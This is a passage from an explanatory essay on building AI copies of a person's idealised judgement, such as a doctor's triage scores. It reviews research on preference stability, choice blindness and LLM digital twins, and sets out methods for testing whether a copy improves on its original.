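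To detect confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would vary the number of features that people have to consider, from three to six to nine. If the surgeon gives a patient's drinking a lot of weight only when there are nine features, the extra ones may have confused the surgeon, and the model could use the weight from the simpler comparisons. But the extra features may instead have changed how much drinking matters. Having many children, for instance, may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. They hadn't run all of these experiments, and claim only that nothing in principle prevents them from working.

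### Principles she accepts and choices that break them

People can also judge their own choices against a general principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied how 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, did this with six principles from decision theory. One is that if you choose A from A, B and C, you should also choose A when only A and B are available.

For each principle, participants first decided whether to let it choose between gambles for them or to choose for themselves. They could win real money from these decisions. On average, about 85 per cent accepted a principle. To test whether people would accept any principle they were offered, the researchers also offered the opposite of each one, such as choosing B over A after choosing A from three options that included B. Only about 10 per cent accepted these.

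Everyone then made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because people often break the principles when choosing between them. Those who had accepted a principle broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each principle they had accepted next to their choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the principle, do both or do neither.

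| Response to a conflict | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the principle | 47% |
| Gave up the principle and kept the choices | 13% |
| Kept both | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistakes by people's own standards. The choices alone could not have shown this, because people who accepted a principle broke it about as often as people who did not. But in half of the conflicts, people kept their choices even after seeing that they had broken the principle. If the doctor is at all like them, a builder who enforces every principle the doctor accepts will overrule many decisions she would defend. It is safer to show her each conflict, correct the decisions she revises, and treat those she leaves inconsistent as unsettled.

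People might also revise a choice because they feel pressure to, even if they don't think it was a mistake. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by using neutral language and making it equally easy to change the choice or the principle. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) found that many people kept breaking one such principle after reading an argument for it, which suggests that people don't simply give in. However, in a shorter online version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the principles. They may have made more real mistakes or been more willing to defer.

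### Predicting second thoughts

The doctor can't reconsider thousands of past decisions, but she could reconsider a few hundred, and a program might learn from these how her reconsidered decisions differ from the originals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried something similar in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Careful judgements take longer to collect than quick ones, so they wanted to train programs on many quick judgements and a few slow ones. This approach doesn't require right answers, so it would suit judgements of value.

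They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, people gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another minute to revise it, and then three more minutes. In the other task, people judged whether statements by politicians and journalists were true. They started with 30 seconds, had up to six minutes for the last stage, and could search the web.

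The programs had to predict what probability a given person would settle on. The table shows their mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Prediction | Estimating quantities | Checking political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best program, trained with all the available slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best program, trained with about 3 per cent of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |

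Quick judgements therefore helped, at least with the estimates. But one of the two best programs used only everyone's answers to the same question, ignoring who was answering and what the question was about. The programs that tried to model individuals gained little or nothing from doing so. Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unsuitable for this purpose, for three reasons.

People's slow answers were too similar to their quick ones, so there was little change to predict. Half of the participants answered no more than five questions in a task, which made it hard to distinguish differences between people from noise. Evans and colleagues couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of participants were all equally accurate. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the programs also couldn't learn from the wording which questions people would find difficult. This last problem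 is smaller now, because current language models already know a great deal about most subjects.

Noise would still be a problem with the doctor. Suppose that when she has ten minutes to think, she scores breathless patients 3 points lower on average than she does at first glance. If both scores are as noisy as usual, the standard error of the average difference is 1.8 points with 40 such patients, so the builder could easily miss the effect or misjudge its size. With 160 patients, the standard error is 0.9 points. The builder should therefore use the doctor's time on many cases of the few kinds where second thoughts seem likely to matter. She also needs something to do in the ten minutes, such as reading test results or asking a colleague, or she may just repeat her first answer.

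### Answers that change from one week to the next

The doctor's opinion about which decisions were mistakes may be unstable. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people who should get a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial questions, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Vijay Keswani and colleagues found similar rates in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Some people's choices also implied that they weighed factors differently in different sessions, and models predicted these people's choices less well.

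The builder should therefore ask about a suspected mistake more than once. Suppose the surgeon has a settled view about two patients but gives an answer that contradicts it 8 per cent of the time. Two answers will disagree about 15 per cent of the time, but the majority of three answers will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

Taking a majority makes no sense if the surgeon has changed her mind, and the order of her answers is only weak evidence of that. If she favours the younger patient in three sessions and then the one who has waited longer in the next three, this suggests a change of view, but three answers of each kind in random order would also fall into two unbroken runs one time in ten. It helps to ask her what happened between the third and fourth sessions, because a patient she met or an argument she heard would be better evidence of a real change than the pattern alone.

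### When she rejects the copy's account of her

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers what a personal AI adviser should do when its user disagrees with its description of them. Lang's adviser has one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and it gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host is offering. The adviser reminds the user that they had wanted to give up meat, and the user replies that they don't recognise themselves in that aim. The adviser may have misunderstood the user, the user may have changed, or the user may be making excuses.

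Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that keeps to the values the user started with ("drops anchor") will ignore real changes in them, while one that accepts whatever the user says now ("chases the horizon") will go along with every excuse.

The doctor told the builder that she admires a former teacher who looked out for quiet patients. Suppose that at the end of a night shift, the copy recommends a bed for a quiet man, and she objects that nobody should get a bed for being quiet.

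| Explanation | What she might say | Supporting evidence | What the builder should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy is wrong about her | "I never thought that" | She had only meant that one should check on quiet patients, not score them higher | Correct the copy's account of her values |
| She has changed her mind | "I don't think that any more" | She can explain why, and says the same when rested | Use the new view from now on |
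| She is excusing a lapse | Either of these | She says it only when the ward is full, and regrets it later | Keep the copy as it is |

Her answer isn't enough to tell these apart, because someone making excuses may sincerely believe them. Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes weakness of will as a conflict between two ways of valuing things, where the person endorses one on reflection but acts on the other. Lang thinks the adviser should normally support the one the person endorses. But he allows for exceptions like Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. Huck's behaviour was better than his principles, so an adviser that held him to those principles would have made him behave worse.

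Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what the user used to believe, what they felt when they heard the advice, and why the old view no longer seems right. If the user feels they have let themselves down, that suggests a lapse, but if the old value feels foreign to them, that suggests a real change. The adviser also has to explain its own doubts. It can ask for a fuller explanation when a change is large and sudden, but it can't overrule the user's decisions. If the evidence doesn't favour any of the explanations, the adviser doesn't change its models until it learns more.

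Asking the person is sensible, but nobody has shown that it can tell lapses from real changes. It also favours people who are good at giving reasons. The copy could accept an articulate doctor's excuse, and it might reject a real change because the doctor can't explain it. The builder should therefore also look at what she does on a quiet morning when she is well rested and has less to excuse. The conversation has to wait for a quiet time too, since she can't discuss her values while patients are waiting.

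### Finding a judgement or creating one

A conversation like this could also change the judgement that the builder is trying to find. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model trained on a person's writings, conversations and behaviour. It would tell the person which values their past choices suggest, with a confidence level and an explanation. In one example, Alex cares about her family but visits them less and less after starting a demanding job. The model would point out that work now seems to come before family, and she could decide whether she wanted that.

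Giubilini and colleagues call this a "moral mirror". One advantage is that records can correct people's memories of their past choices, which tend to be flattering. The researchers acknowledge that the program is hypothetical, and that an environmentalist who learns how far they fall short might give up on the cause.

Philosophers disagree about whether people discover their true selves or create them. Giubilini and colleagues think both views are partly right, because a fairly stable self guides a person's choices over the short and medium term, while those choices gradually reshape it. If they are right, it is fine for a conversation to lead the doctor to a new view, as long as the view comes from her own thinking. The danger is that she might adopt it because the copy attributed it to her. Lang worries that people who trust machines too readily may accept false claims about themselves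 and then start to behave as those claims describe.

Experiments on choice blindness strengthen this worry. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

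In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did the same with moral opinions, using a questionnaire that secretly reversed two of people's answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people corrected only about half of the reversed answers in a study of political opinions. When they rated the same issues a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons for those answers.

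That last result is a problem for Lang's remedy, which relies on asking people for reasons. If the copy attributes a view to the doctor that she doesn't hold, and she doesn't notice, explaining that view could lead her to adopt it. But people did correct many of the reversals, and a doctor may hold firmer views about her own patients than most people do about political issues in a survey.

The builder can test how readily she agrees with false descriptions of herself. If she consents in advance, the builder could reverse a few of her earlier statements, show them to her among unaltered ones, and tell her afterwards which were reversed. Suppose she accepts 80 per cent of the true statements and 50 per cent of the reversed ones. If a new claim by the copy is as likely to be right as wrong, her agreement raises the probability that it is right only from 50 to 62 per cent. If she accepts just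 10 per cent of the reversed statements, her agreement raises it to 89 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck used opposite principles for a similar purpose, and their participants were good at rejecting what they didn't believe.

The builder should also ask the doctor to judge a case before showing her the copy's judgement. A few weeks after a conversation that changed her mind, she can judge some new cases without the copy. If she has gone back to her old view, the conversation probably influenced her only briefly. If she still holds the new view, the builder can update the copy to include it, although she may not have held it before the conversation.

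## Building the copy from a language model

The doctor gives her explanations, second thoughts and changes of mind in words, which a language model can use but a weighted sum can't. Developers build a language model by training a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which they call post-training. The training text contains far more medicine than the doctor has read, and a good deal of psychology about how doctors make mistakes.

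### Two ways to add the doctor

The simpler way, which leaves the network unchanged, is to put her history in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The builder writes out some of her past cases with the scores she gave, adds what she has said about her values, describes a new patient and asks the model what she would say. If each case takes about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), a month of 300 cases takes about 30,000, which current models can easily accept.

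The other way is fine-tuning, which changes the network through further training. The builder adjusts the network to make her recorded answers more probable, using the same penalty as in behavioural cloning. Fine-tuning can use years of cases, but like any clone, the resulting model may reproduce her mistakes or memorise individual decisions.

Either way, the model can already score patients before it receives any of her cases. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, suggest thinking of the general model's answer as a starting expectation, which a person's data then shift towards that person. In its simplest form,

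copy's score = w × her usual score + (1 − w) × general model's score,

where w is the weight her data receive, between 0 and 1. Language models don't literally compute this average, but it shows what can go wrong.

Suppose the general model accurately scores patients on urgency alone. A breathless patient has a true urgency of 60, but the doctor gives 66 because breathlessness alarms her too much. A terrified patient has the same true urgency, and the doctor gives 68 because she deliberately adds 8 points for frightened people.

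| Weight on her data | Breathless patient | Frightened patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a clone) | 66 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 0 (the general model) | 60 | 60 |
| What she would want | 60 | 68 |

With a weight of 0.5, the copy makes half her error about breathlessness, so it would be more accurate than she is when compared with patients' outcomes. But it also halves the priority she gives to frightened people, and no weight produces both 60 and 68. The copy is more rational than the doctor only because the general model doesn't make her error about breathlessness. It hasn't learned which of her differences from the general model she would want to keep.

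The general model also has tendencies of its own, not all of them improvements. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave many language models questionnaires about rationality from six fields, including psychology, economics and game theory. It reports that the models were more inclined to cooperate than people are, and more like one another.

### From interviews to 500 questions

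In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used the prompt method to imitate 1,052 people, working from transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. They then tested the copies on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The copies reproduced the people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Peng and colleagues point out that the data aren't public, and that nobody outside the project can tell how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions.

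Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, made a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, for the same purpose. They paid 2,058 people in the United States to answer 500 questions in three weekly rounds. More than half (279) came from personality tests. The others covered reasoning and knowledge, economic preferences, demographics, purchases at various prices, and 16 experiments on biases. In a fourth round, the researchers repeated the experiments and the purchase questions to measure how consistently people answered.

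Researchers built a copy, or "digital twin", of each person without using that person's answers to the bias experiments, then had the twin predict those answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins' average accuracy was 71.7 per cent, which is 87.7 per cent of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. The twins also reproduced about half of the experimental effects tested.

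Both percentages are high, but neither measures how much of the accuracy came from the personal data. If most people answer a question similarly, a model could do well by predicting the typical answer for everyone.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues invited the people in Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news story or apply for a certain job. The researchers chose the outcomes and the main measures of performance before collecting the data. *Science Advances* has published the study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

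Each twin was the language model GPT-4.1 with one person's earlier answers in the prompt, and it answered the same new questions as that person. To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the distance between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation across people between the person's answer and the twin's.

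| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

About 88 per cent of the twins' gain in accuracy over random answers required no information about the person. Nearly all the rest came from facts such as age, income and political party, and the difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could be due to chance. The other answers, which took each person more than two hours to give, improved only the correlation. Even then, the correlation was 0.20, so the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

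A twin's answers can correlate well with people's real answers without being accurate, because the twin can get a person's position relative to others right while getting the answer itself wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Given all their data, it might answer 3 and 5. Both answers are still off by one point, but they now show which person feels less in control. A builder could correct a constant error like this by asking the person a few questions.

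Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by recognising which statements most people agree with. Similarly, a copy of the doctor could do well by giving sicker patients higher scores, as any competent doctor does. To find out whether the copy has learned her particular judgement, the builder needs to check whether it differs from her colleagues in the ways she does.

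The twins differed too little from the general model. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.175 from those of a model with no personal data, and by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. When the researchers asked about their fathers' education, almost every twin answered that their father had only finished high school.

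The personal data were part of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same data, together with up to 650 other people's answers to each new question. Its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. Noise in people's answers lowers every such correlation, but noise alone can't explain figures this low. If people's answers had a retest correlation of only 0.5, a perfect copy without noise would still reach about 0.71 (√0.5). Personality tests and shopping choices probably reveal little about whether someone will trust a hiring algorithm.

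This is a reason to expect the doctor's copy to do better, because her past scores come from the same task the copy has to do. The twins also did much better on some outcomes than on others. For the feeling of lacking control, twins given all of a person's data reached a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.11 for those given only demographics. The full data included questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which may well have helped.

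### More rational than the original

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were "hyper-rational", meaning that they knew more and reasoned more correctly than the people they represented. The twins did not err as those people did, even though the prompt told the model to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases" and included each person's answers to the 16 bias experiments.

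Some of this was knowledge. The twins knew much more than people about the fees businesses charge and how platforms such as Netflix and TikTok choose what to recommend. They were more likely to consider how their choice of what to watch would affect future recommendations. They also picked the recommended behaviour much more often than people did in questions about handling numbers at work.

Such knowledge improves the copy if the builder wants the doctor's informed judgement. For example, the copy could account for a drug interaction she has forgotten. But a copy of her rested judgement should ignore that interaction, because she still wouldn't know about it after a night's sleep.

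The evidence about biases is more mixed. In one study, 501 people and their twins chose between products such as printers. The researchers sometimes added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the first two but not the other. This tends to make the option that beats it more popular, even though that option hasn't changed. People showed this attraction effect but the twins didn't, possibly because the twins chose the favoured option far more often than people did overall, which left little room for its share to increase. Peng and colleagues also count the twins' lack of a preference for compromise options as a sign of hyper-rationality, but this is weak evidence because the people as a group didn't show that preference either.

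In another study, 600 people and their twins chose whether to be organ donors and whether to be on a green energy tariff. Some were enrolled by default and could opt out, while others had to opt in.

| Default choice | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Green energy, with new company names | stayed with the default more often | no clear effect |
| Organ donation, in the original wording | no clear effect | stayed with the default much more often |

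The organ donation question came word for word from a famous 2003 experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins reproduced the experiment's result because the model's training text described it. The energy question was also adapted from published work, but the organ donation result is much better known.

The same thing happened with news headlines. Earlier research had found that people share fewer false political stories after being prompted to think about accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,003 people and entertaining headlines, such as one about a singing spider. The prompts made no reliable difference to what people would share, but the twins became better at telling true headlines from false ones, as the earlier research would predict.

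So the twins lacked some of their originals' biases and had others that their originals didn't. A copy of the doctor could differ from her in both ways. Psychologists have written a lot about doctors who stick too closely to their first diagnosis, so the copy might do this even if she doesn't. It might also lose her alarm about breathless patients, which is particular to her. If the builder then compared the two, the copy would seem to have corrected one of her faults and revealed another, when it had only replaced her habits with those in its training text.

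A related problem arises when the builder asks a language model to explain the doctor's decisions. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues compared several models of the time with a large collection of people's choices between gambles. When the models predicted or simulated these choices, they made people look more rational than they are, with choices closer to always picking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People also tend to assume that others are rational, and the models' inferences about what someone wanted were similar to people's. Such a model would probably infer from the doctor's higher threshold for admitting patients over 80 that she values their treatment less, and would be less likely to infer that she misjudges their risk.

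None of this shows that the twins' rational answers were worse than the people's own. Peng and colleagues scored the twins against people's actual answers, which suits the average target. Even if a twin had given exactly the answer the person would reach after careful thought, any difference from the person's actual answer would have counted as an error. But a model without any personal data is also knowledgeable and good with numbers, so a twin's rational answer is no evidence that it has found that person's better judgement.

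### Newer models and further training

Peng and colleagues tried several ways to improve the twins. Lowering GPT-4.1's temperature to zero raised the correlation to 0.23, the best result they obtained. Replacing each person's full answers with a summary about a tenth as long made little difference. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Google's Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Stronger models released since then may score patients' urgency more accurately, but a model can improve at that without becoming more like the doctor.

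Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the whole Twin-2K-500 dataset. They gave it each person's questions with the answers hidden and trained it to fill them all in, hoping it would learn how one person's answers relate to each other. The fine-tuned model did no better on the new studies and became worse at following instructions about the format of its answers. Because they trained it on everyone at once, the result doesn't show what fine-tuning on many decisions by one doctor would achieve.

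They also tested Centaur, which other researchers made by training Meta's Llama on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur was more accurate than the Llama model it came from, but twins built on it did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. This may be partly because Centaur had been trained to answer one question at a time and had not been trained to use a description of a person. Training on thousands of people's choices also teaches a model their typical mistakes, which may be a drawback for a builder who wants to remove the doctor's mistakes.

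Wang and colleagues asked how much human data such twins could replace. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 data, and added a study of what Americans think the other party's supporters believe about them. This added study should have suited the twins, because a person's party matters directly to the question. They found that twins can reproduce average effects while containing little information about who differs from the average. For example, randomly reassigning the twins' answers to different people would leave every average unchanged, even though the twins would no longer represent their originals.

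The methods they used combine many predictions with a smaller number of real answers. The real answers correct the predictions' average error, and the correlation r between the two determines how much effort the predictions save. In the simplest case, where predictions cost nothing and the aim is to estimate an average, the number of real answers needed falls to

1 − r²

of what it would otherwise be. At a correlation of 0.20, 96 people with twins are as informative as 100 people without them. Suppose instead that the builder wants to know whether the doctor's average score has risen since last year, and has a copy whose scores correlate with hers at 0.75. Then 44 of her scores can do the work of 100. Wang and colleagues found that newer models and more information about each person improved some measures, but didn't reliably reduce the amount of human data needed.

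### Leaving the errors to the model and the values to the doctor

There is still a good case for starting from a language model. The builder can't tell from the doctor's choices alone which ones are mistakes, so he or she needs a theory of how the doctor errs. A language model's training text contains many such theories, and many examples of people calling something a mistake and explaining why. Stuart Armstrong's optimistic scenario relied on texts of this kind. The builder could take the account of error from the general model and the values from the doctor's decisions and explanations.

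Peng and colleagues similarly describe today's twins as hyper-rational and almost all-knowing versions of people, which may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as exact copies. This sounds a lot like Danaher and Nyholm's idealised duplicate. But they add that some of the twins' values come from the underlying model, and a division of labour that leaves the values to the doctor would have to keep those out.

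The model would also have to apply its general knowledge of error to her in particular. Suppose its training text suggests that when doctors set a higher threshold for older patients, 80 per cent of them are misjudging the risk and 20 per cent really do value these admissions less. This is a reasonable starting point. The hospital then shows the doctor reliable risk estimates, and she keeps her threshold at 15 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this when a doctor has been misjudging the risk and a 90 per cent chance when she hasn't, the probability that the threshold reflects her values rises to

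(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

The copy should now lean towards leaving her threshold alone. A model that stays too close to its starting expectation, as the twins did, would keep correcting her for a mistake that other doctors make. The builder can avoid this by using the language model only to propose explanations and starting probabilities, and updating those probabilities separately. The language model may also suggest explanations the builder would have missed, such as the nurse at the doctor's previous hospital who visited patients after they went home.

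Keeping the model's values out is harder. The twins were more trusting of other people than their originals were, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Their answers correlated less with people's where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, and they seemed to favour that answer. Many of a doctor's value judgements also have a more socially acceptable answer. If the transplant surgeon privately thinks that a patient's drinking should count against them, a copy might give the more generous answer, and an observer could easily mistake this for the surgeon's idealised judgement.

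The builder also can't rely on the copy to show how the doctor would reconsider a judgement. In one of the 19 studies, people and their twins considered the opposite side of an issue, and the twins' attitudes changed less than the people's. If the builder gives the copy a colleague's argument and its score doesn't change, the doctor might still have found the argument convincing.

The safest division of work keeps the two parts of the score separate. For the breathless man who lives alone, the general model would supply only the medical urgency of 60, and the doctor's 7 points for his living alone would bring the total to 67, so he would get a bed. If the builder instead puts everything into one prompt, and the model averages her informed score of 67 with its own 60, the copy gives 63.5 and he goes home.

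## Testing whether the copy judges better and still judges for that person

A builder can judge an ordinary clone by how many of the doctor's new decisions it matches. But an idealised copy has to disagree with her wherever she errs, so a perfect match would mean it had kept all her faults. A poor match doesn't show improvement either, because a copy that guessed at random would also disagree with her often. A copy can pass any one test for the wrong reason, so the builder needs several, all on cases not used in training.

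### Accuracy against outcomes

Where a criterion exists, the builder should start with it. The doctor and the copy each write down the chance that a new patient will get worse within a day, without seeing the other's estimate. The builder then compares their mean squared errors, counting the outcome as 1 if the patient got worse and 0 if not. Suppose that 12 per cent of older patients get worse, and that the doctor puts the chance at 8 per cent for all of them while the copy puts it at 12 per cent. Her mean squared error is 0.1072 and the copy's is 0.1056. Because the difference is so small, the builder needs outcomes for about 1,000 older patients to be reasonably sure that the copy is better.

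A general medical program could do just as well on this test, so the builder still has to check that the copy reflects her own judgement.

### How much of the agreement comes from her data

Suppose the doctor judges some old cases again, choosing between a bed and the waiting room, and repeats her original choice 80 per cent of the time. The copy matches her choices 75 per cent of the time, and a generic model without her data matches them 72 per cent of the time. The copy has reached 94 per cent of her retest agreement, but the generic model has reached 90 per cent. Her data account for 3 of the 8 percentage points between the generic model's agreement with her and her own retest agreement.

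Even 80 per cent isn't a strict ceiling. When she judges a case twice, she can slip either time, but a copy without noise never slips. If she gives her usual answer with the same probability q in every case, then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80,

which makes q about 0.89. A copy that always gave her usual answer would match 89 per cent of her choices. If her inconsistency instead came entirely from cases in which she might as well toss a coin, that copy would match only 80 per cent. So there are between 8 and 17 points available, and her data have supplied 3 of them.

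Those 3 points could also be luck. If the copy and the generic model give different answers in 15 per cent of cases, the standard error of the gain is 1.9 points with 400 test cases and about 1 point with 1,600.

A real gain may still have little to do with her in particular. The builder should train copies of several colleagues in the same way and test them on her decisions. If their copies match her 74 per cent of the time, 2 of the 3 points gained come from habits the hospital's doctors share. The chess copies passed a similar test, since researchers could use them to pick out one player among 400.

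### Planting a bias

None of these comparisons shows whether the builder's method can distinguish a bias from a value. Testing that requires a decision-maker whose values are known, which the builder can simulate. The builder writes a program that makes decisions about patients using a chosen reward function, with a chosen bias and a realistic amount of noise, and runs it to generate as many records as the real doctor has. The builder then applies the whole method to these records and checks whether it recovers the reward function.

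The simulated doctors should include some who have unusual values but no bias. Suppose the builder simulates 50 doctors who misjudge older patients' risk and 50 who judge it correctly but place less value on admitting older patients. The method diagnoses misjudgement in 45 of the first group, but also in 15 of the second. So 15 of its 60 diagnoses are wrong, and in those cases it would have corrected a doctor who wasn't making a mistake.

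If the copy starts from a language model, some of the planted biases should be odd ones that are unlikely to appear in its training text, such as excessive alarm about injuries on the left side of the body. The builder should also plant a bias that the method doesn't allow for, to see whether the method reports a poor fit or confidently gives the wrong explanation.

Failing this test is a good reason to reject a method, but passing it is weaker evidence that the method works, because the real doctor may err in ways nobody thought to simulate. The simulation also has to produce any other input the method uses, such as the doctor's answers to questions. If the simulated doctor always described her own values correctly, the task would be too easy.

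### Asking her without telling her whose answer it is

The last test is whether the doctor, on reflection, prefers the copy's answers to her own. The builder takes cases on which she and the copy disagreed, waits until she has likely forgotten them, and shows her both answers without saying where either came from. She gets the time and information that the target specifies. The builder hides the sources because people often defend answers they never gave when told those answers are their own.

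She might still prefer the alternative just because she assumes her first answer must have been flawed. So the builder mixes in decoys from cases where the copy agreed with her and the generic model didn't. In these, the alternative is the generic model's answer.

Suppose she prefers the alternative in 60 per cent of the copy's cases and 35 per cent of the decoys. If a share x of the copy's changes are ones she would always endorse, and she accepts the rest as readily as she accepts decoys, then

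x + 0.35(1 − x) = 0.60,

and x is about 0.38. Without the decoys, the builder would have believed that she endorsed 60 per cent. Some of the generic model's answers may be real improvements, in which case 0.38 is too low.

### Sorting the disagreements

The overall rates don't show what kind of change the copy has made. When it disagrees with the person, it may have removed a slip, corrected a bias, lost some of the person's expertise, or added a value from somewhere else.

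| What the copy has done | When she judges the case again | Other evidence | What the builder should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a slip | She usually gives the copy's answer | None needed | Keep the change |
| Corrected a bias | She repeats her own answer | Outcomes favour the copy, or she agrees once she sees the evidence | Keep the change and tell her about it |
| Lost expertise | She repeats her own answer | Outcomes favour her, and she can often point to something the copy didn't have | Record what she noticed, or leave such cases to her |
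| Imported a value | She repeats her own answer | Her predictions are as good as the copy's, and she rejects its answer on reflection | Restore the weight she gives that value |

Suppose the copy disagrees with her on 250 of 1,000 test cases. Assume again that she gives her usual answer 89 per cent of the time in every case. If the copy gives her usual answer in a share c of the cases, it matches her decisions in a share 0.89c + 0.11(1 − c) of all cases. That share is 0.75 here, so c is about 0.82, or 820 cases. She slips in 11 per cent of those 820, so about 90 of the 250 disagreements are slips that the copy has removed. In the other 160, the copy departs from what she usually does.

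The 90 slips are 36 per cent of the disagreements, and the endorsement test suggested that she really endorsed about 38 per cent. Removing slips could explain almost all of her endorsements, so the builder couldn't yet claim to have corrected any bias. To identify the slips, the builder can have her judge each of the 250 cases three more times, on different shifts. The majority of three answers would differ from her usual answer only about 4 per cent of the time.

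The builder can use outcomes to sort the remaining 160 only in groups. If the copy gives one patient a 12 per cent risk and the patient stays well, that doesn't show whether the estimate was right. The builder has to group similar disagreements, such as all the breathless patients whom the copy scored lower than she did. If those patients did no worse than the copy predicted, it has probably corrected her tendency to overestimate the risk from breathlessness. If the patients she scored higher because they were grey in the face got worse more often than the copy predicted, the copy is missing something she could see.

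A value that comes from the model instead of the doctor is easiest to miss when the doctor's own preference is unpopular or the model's seems sensible. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) warns that a clinical system may favour aggressive treatment by default when the patient wants a conservative approach, and proposes labels that disclose such defaults. The builder can look for these defaults by giving the copy the same case twice with opposite statements of what the doctor values. If she has said that frightened patients should get 8 extra points, and withdrawing that statement lowers the copy's score by only 4, the other 4 points come from the model's own view.

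### The patient who can no longer answer

Unlike the doctor, an unconscious patient can't reject a copy that gets her wrong. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive by tube feeding. In many countries, relatives in this position are supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen.

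*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of studies from 1966 to 2005 in which surrogates, the people deciding for a patient, guessed wrong about 32 per cent of the time in hypothetical scenarios. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Both claims can be true if easier cases raise the average.

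Meier and colleagues also compared what 667 Swiss people over 50 thought their partners wanted with what the partners said. On average, participants gave their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for 5.1 of 11 end-of-life preferences, and were on the right side of the scale for 8.6. They correctly answered an average of 1.9 of 3 questions about medical treatment. More than 80 per cent felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

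*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first formal proposal, in 2014, to predict such preferences statistically. Their model would use surveys to find out what people who share traits such as age, religion and education tend to want. Critics objected that a decision about S should rest on her own values instead of those of people like her. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised predictor called the P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material such as her emails, health records, questionnaire answers and choices in test cases. It would also predict how much say she would want her family to have, and how sure she would be.

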